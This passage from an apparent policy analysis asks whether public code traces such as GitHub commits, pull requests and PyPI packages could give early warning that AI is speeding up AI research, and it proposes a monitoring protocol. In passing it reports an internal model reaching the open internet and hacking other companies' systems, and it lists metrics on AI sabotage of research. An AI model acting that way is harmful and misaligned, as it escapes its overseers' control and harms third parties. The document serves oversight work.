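| Uplift needed to double progress (Cotra) | 4 to 9 at first, later about 10 | Inferred from METR's result |

Only the first two rows rest on direct measurements, and neither measures the research speedup. The number of lines can rise without the research getting better. The index can rise faster for reasons other than AI assistance, such as a larger training run or a new method that people came up with themselves.

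### What outsiders could have worked out

Outsiders could have found signs of an acceleration in Anthropic's published model scores, but they could not have reliably estimated its size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* fitted a trend to the company's index after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Growth had sped up 1.86-fold if the trend changed at Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it changed at Opus 4.6. Todd noted at the time that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large training run. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone still allowed that interpretation in November, but the recent internal models made it untenable. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

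Independent tests were even less informative. Epoch AI found that, on three measures, the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, and the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The faster growth also coincided with new training methods and greater use of computing power to answer questions, so its timing is weak evidence about whether AI was speeding up research.

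Well-informed observers underestimated the change. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the uplift at about 1.6 in spring 2026, which Todd converted into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic came closer, estimating at least 1.5 in its September system card for Opus 5.5.

Public code would have led to an underestimate too. Under Kwa's simple model, the 2.8-fold rise in median output that Bodkin and colleagues found among regular contributors implies an uplift of 1.7, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a research speedup of 1.3. Public repositories also don't record how much computing power a company uses for training, which METR needed to know to rule out extra chips as the cause of the acceleration.

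## Using public traces as an early warning

Public traces are too imprecise to show how much faster AI research has become, but they might still work as an early warning. A warning only has to alert someone in time that research may be speeding up and that they should ask for better evidence.

### What a warning needs

An analyst can treat a rise in a public data series as a warning only after defining the event precisely, finding a signal that moves before it, choosing a threshold in advance, estimating the false-alarm rate, and getting someone to agree to act on the warning.

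*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This threshold is hard to apply because "substantially automate" is ambiguous. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Anthropic had therefore passed the halfway mark only if collaboration counts as substantial automation.

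Companies' own thresholds differ too. Anthropic's is a doubled pace of progress, while OpenAI's "High" threshold, as Chan and colleagues describe it, is a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. A company could pass OpenAI's threshold without passing Anthropic's, because progress also depends on chips, which better assistants don't supply. For the test below, the event is a sustained rise in the pace of AI progress at a leading company, caused largely by AI.

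To give early warning, a public trace also has to change early. Toner and colleagues class tests of AI capabilities as possible leading indicators, because a system must be able to do a job before anyone can hand it over. They class signs of AI use inside companies as trailing indicators. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own proposed metrics lag, and add that the relationship between the metrics and progress may be very uneven. AI could do almost all the work while progress is still limited by the need for people to set the research direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

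The RAND review warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disputed what each milestone meant. An alarm is more likely to lead to action if the planned response is a small step that someone has already agreed to take, such as requesting data.

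### Testing the signals against 2025 and 2026

METR found that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so the period since then offers one real test of whether the speedup could have been detected earlier from public traces.

AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that public commits rose from 27.7 million in the week of September 29, 2025, to 57.8 million in the week of March 16, 2026. GitHub had reported that pushes grew about 25% a year for 2025. If commits had grown at that rate, the March figure would have been about 31 million, so the actual count was almost 90% above trend. Pushes and commits are different measures, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

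Merged pull requests also rose above their earlier trend. *Ninety Million Pull Requests* (basilsworkshop, 2026) relays an update by GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, after two incidents in late April 2026. He reported 90 million merged pull requests a month and said that agents' work began accelerating sharply in mid-December 2025. Extending the growth of the two previous years gives about 55 million for April, so the reported total was roughly 60% above trend, although GitHub may have included more private work than before. GitHub also raised its target for expanding capacity from 10 times to 30 times. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's operating chief on another early sign, the use of the company's automated testing service, which rose from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion in a still unfinished week in April 2026.

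PyPI data showed no clear early sign of a speedup from AI. Growth in new packages had only returned to about its old rate, and that return probably began before coding agents existed. The high count in March 2026 looks like an exception.

The table lists these changes alongside the evidence about AI research itself. It also includes AI World's (2026) count of pull requests that name an agent as co-author in 1 million critical open-source repositories.

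| Signal | When it changed | When outsiders could read about it |
|---|---|---|
| New PyPI packages | August 2024 at the earliest; high count in March 2026 | April 2026, for the March count |
| Anthropic's model scores | October 2025 | April 2026; METR's assessment in November |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic | 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025 | June 2026 |
| Public commits and merged pull requests | Mid-December 2025, by GitHub's account | April 2026 |
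| Agent-marked pull requests in critical repositories | From 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI's independent model scores | No recent speedup visible by August 2026 | August 2026 |

The trend in commits and pull requests changed before most of the evidence about AI research became public. An analyst who collected GitHub's data every week could probably have seen the change by February 2026, about two months before Anthropic published its faster scores and nine months before METR's assessment. By February, however, Anthropic's progress had already been faster for several months.

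One would expect this order if better models caused both changes. AI companies' staff often use a new model before its release, so their output should rise before everyone else's. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and GitHub's surge began within weeks. Traces from the general public will therefore tend to lag events inside the companies.

At least one other public signal was about as early and more relevant. In March, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 448* that Cotra had already abandoned her January forecast for software engineering. She had expected that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. METR had already measured this task length at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Clark concluded that the lights were "flashing yellow for a software explosion". He has an interest in the subject as a co-founder of Anthropic,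 but METR's measurement did not depend on his view.

Independent evidence remained mixed for months. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's faster trend with Epoch AI's scores, which showed no recent speedup as of August. The previous month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. Their letter was a warning from people who could see some of the evidence, but it presented none in detail.

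### Coding tools or AI research?

GitHub's surge was not specific to AI research. A platform-wide total counts a student's weather app the same way it counts a better method for training models. The counts would have risen just as much if better coding agents had reached everyone while a chip shortage kept AI research at its old pace.

Markers don't solve this problem. According to AI Focus, Claude Code's public commits rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million a week over the same period, but that increase accounts for only 8% of the growth in all public commits. Undisclosed AI use may explain much of the rest. But even a perfect count of AI-written commits would show only how widely people used the tools.

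Restricting the count to software about AI is of limited help. Popular AI packages already had far more releases than others in 2023, so a warning based on that gap would have come two years too early.

A fairer test is whether AI projects sped up more than other projects with the same tools. Regular contributors to AI developers' repositories opened roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Demirer and colleagues found that developers in general opened 1.65 times as many after adopting supervised agents. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.03, or almost no extra growth. This is a very rough check, because the figures cover different periods and only the second has a control group. But it suggests that a signal specific enough not to be triggered by the spread of coding tools could also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic.

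### How far an alarm should change a forecast

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the event is under way. Her alarm sounds in 80% of cases when the event is under way and in 40% of cases when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the event is under way in 50, and the alarm sounds in 40 of them. It also sounds in 380 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 420 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 9.5%.

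The general formula is

P = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the probability before the alarm, h is the share of true cases in which the alarm sounds (the hit rate), and f is the share of other cases in which it sounds (the false-alarm rate). The table starts from the same 5% and varies the alarm. All the rates are illustrative.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
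|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 40% | 11.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 56.8% | 2.6% |

Even if the first alarm caught every true case, it would be only slightly more reliable, because false alarms would still outnumber true ones by more than seven to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% makes an alarm almost as likely to be true as false. The alarm in the last row misses half of all true cases, but it is the most likely to be right when it sounds.

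For GitHub's totals, a false-alarm rate of 40% may be too low. As long as coding agents are spreading quickly, the totals will probably break from trend whether or not AI research is accelerating. If the alarm sounds equally often in both cases, it provides no information, and the probability of acceleration stays at 5%.

Adding more alarms of the same kind doesn't help much, because commits, pull requests and testing minutes all rise when people start using agents. Two alarms with the rates in the first row would raise the probability to 17% if they were independent, but since they aren't, the second adds little information. Frequent checking also makes a false alarm more likely. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate each month has a 46% chance of sounding falsely at least once a year, if the months are independent.

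The false-alarm rate and hit rate are difficult to estimate. An alarm set at 15% quarterly growth in GitHub's data on cross-border collaboration would have sounded twice since the data began in 2020, once falsely at the start of the pandemic and once in the first quarter of 2026. One false alarm in the 23 earlier quarters suggests a false-alarm rate of about 4%. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single case, the 15% threshold was chosen after looking at the data, and most of those quarters came before coding agents existed. The hit rate is even less certain, because there has been at most one event to detect.

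### A more specific signal

Epoch AI's study of the public Codex repository comes closer to providing an early warning, because it examines a leading AI company's own project and estimates how much work each change represents. For each merged pull request, the researchers asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce the change. They then added up the estimates for each contributor on each day. A small but growing share of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours.

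Small commits distort this method less than they distort a simple count, and wordy code should affect it less if the models base their estimates on the task rather than the length of the code. But a pull request merged on Tuesday may contain two weeks of work, so the estimate for a single day could exceed 24 hours even without AI. The models' estimates may also be wrong in ways that change over time, and replacing the models could create a false trend. An analyst should therefore use the same models for the whole series and compare some of their estimates with recorded working times.

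Codex is also a coding product, not the private software that trains OpenAI's models. Faster work on it is evidence that AI is speeding up some of OpenAI's engineers. That speedup might free them for research, or it might only give customers more features.

### Blind spots

The most important work takes place in private repositories, and companies often use their best models internally before release. Bodkin and colleagues name Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. Toner and colleagues think the gap between internal and public models could widen if research accelerates. If research moved twice as fast, a six-month delay before release would leave public models behind by what used to be a year of progress, and public traces from people using those older models would not reveal it.

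Contributors can also hide their use of AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as poor AI work. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of them, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These contributors are not typical, since projects often reject such work for breaking their rules on AI, and maintainers may have wrongly suspected some of them. Still, rules against AI contributions give people a reason to hide their AI use, which makes markers less reliable in projects that enforce those rules.

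Finally, companies control much of what outsiders can see. A company could have ordinary commercial reasons to make a repository private, stop signing its agents' commits or publish its code in a few large batches. Companies have become less open before. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Chan and colleagues report that many leading companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their models in 2024. An official threshold based on public commits would give companies another reason to reveal less, since crossing it could bring government attention.

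### Proposals for better evidence

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which only the companies can collect:

| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; whether oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance |
| Surveys | Staff views of AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
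| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

How a company divides its computing power may be the most useful of these for detecting automation. Suppose a company uses 10% to run its own coding and research agents and 40% to serve customers, and a year later the shares are 25% and 40%. Business growth alone would tend to raise the customers' share, so the change suggests that the company has handed more of its research to AI. It could also mean that its agents waste computing power.

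Headcount is harder to interpret because hiring may rise until shortly before it falls. Full automation should eventually reduce the number of researchers, but people can become more valuable just before that point, while they still do the tasks AI can't. The performance gap between researchers could widen sooner, if AI makes a few of them far more productive than their colleagues. Chan and colleagues suggest commits as one rough measure of this gap. Public traces can show a similar pattern, such as the growing share of merged pull requests that comes from a few high-volume accounts.

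Toner and colleagues rank their indicators by value and by how easily someone could collect them now. Three rank high on both: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. They also order research tasks by level, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. There may be little evidence about the highest-level tasks until shortly before full automation, so they suggest timing how fast AI advances through the lower levels. This gives earlier warning only if the higher levels aren't much harder.

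The RAND review finds that forecasters lack continuous, real-time insight into what AI models can do. It argues that if major advances come in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and forecasters should track many imperfect signals at once, as financial traders do. The most relevant data, according to the review, is on AI's role in AI research, but AI companies hold the best sources, including commit logs and internal productivity figures. The review describes attempts to infer the level of automation from outside as "far less reliable" and suggests that companies could share data through a trusted consortium.

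These proposals differ on how far the law should require disclosure. Toner and colleagues report that companies already share some information informally with government, and warn that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what is shared. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish data on automation voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. They point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, comes closer to a legal early warning because it would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially accelerate AI research.

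Company data also need checking. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, and recommend that independent organisations corroborate the results. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value of any metric is too high. Their comprehension audits don't require measuring speed. If staff couldn't adequately explain a quarter of the company's research contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they couldn't explain 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

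### Whether public traces are worth monitoring

Public traces are worth monitoring mainly because a small team can collect them every day without anyone's permission. Saved copies also let others check the results years later. If company reports are patchy or late, traces may be the only continuous record. They can also contradict those reports, for instance if a company reports little use of agents while its public repositories contain a growing amount of work by agents. Traces also provide a baseline for internal data, because a threefold increase in the code a company's engineers merge is less remarkable if engineers everywhere show the same increase.

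However, the broad signals react to any popular coding tool, and the narrow ones come from a few repositories that companies can close. Officials could also start ignoring the system after frequent false alarms, or be falsely reassured when there are no alarms. In the illustrative table, the most trustworthy alarm misses half of all true cases. Officials can therefore reasonably use traces to decide when to ask companies additional questions, but traces are a poor reason to postpone routine reporting.

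### A monitoring protocol

An independent research group could run the following protocol and send its findings to a named official. In the United States, that official could be someone at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models. Fist and colleagues propose that the center receive at least $84 million a year.

| Series | Comparison | Update |
|---|---|---|
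| A. Merged pull requests per regular contributor in AI repositories | Similar projects unrelated to AI | Monthly |
| B. Estimated unaided hours of work per regular contributor, by Epoch AI's method | The same projects as for A | Quarterly |
| C. Progress by AI agents from a fixed starting point in a model-training contest | Earlier agents with the same computing power | At each major model release |
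| D. Independent scores and task lengths for new AI models | Their own earlier trend | At each major model release |
| E. GitHub totals, marked work by tool, and new PyPI packages | Trend from 2019 to 2024 | Monthly, for context only |

For A and B, the group should choose training libraries, inference engines and laboratory tools using only information available at the start of 2025, and keep any that later failed. It should match each one with a comparison project of similar age, size, programming language and corporate funding. The group should save a copy of the data every week, count pull requests only once they are eight weeks old, so that they have had time to merge, and record any repository that goes private.

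The measure to watch is excess growth:

excess = (AI projects now ÷ AI projects at the start) ÷ (comparison projects now ÷ comparison projects at the start)

If regular contributors to AI projects go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 25, and those in comparison projects go from 10 to 20, the excess is 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25. Dividing removes the doubling that both groups share, along with most of the effect of better coding tools.

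The group should set its threshold by running the same calculation on 2019–2024, when AI research was not accelerating in this way, and finding how large the excess became. A threshold of 1.3 would be a reasonable starting point if it would have produced at most one false alarm in those six years. The group should publish the threshold before using it and apply any changes only to future quarters. Series E can't trigger an alarm, because its growth mainly reflects the use of coding tools.

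The official should request internal data from the leading companies when the excess in both A and B is above the threshold for two consecutive quarters and progress in C or D is also faster. The excess should persist when the group leaves out any single company and any high-volume accounts, and hiring or a change in how projects record their work should not explain it. The request should ask how the companies' unreleased models score, how the companies divide their computing power between internal agents and customers, how their researchers spend their time, and what share of experiments AI designed.
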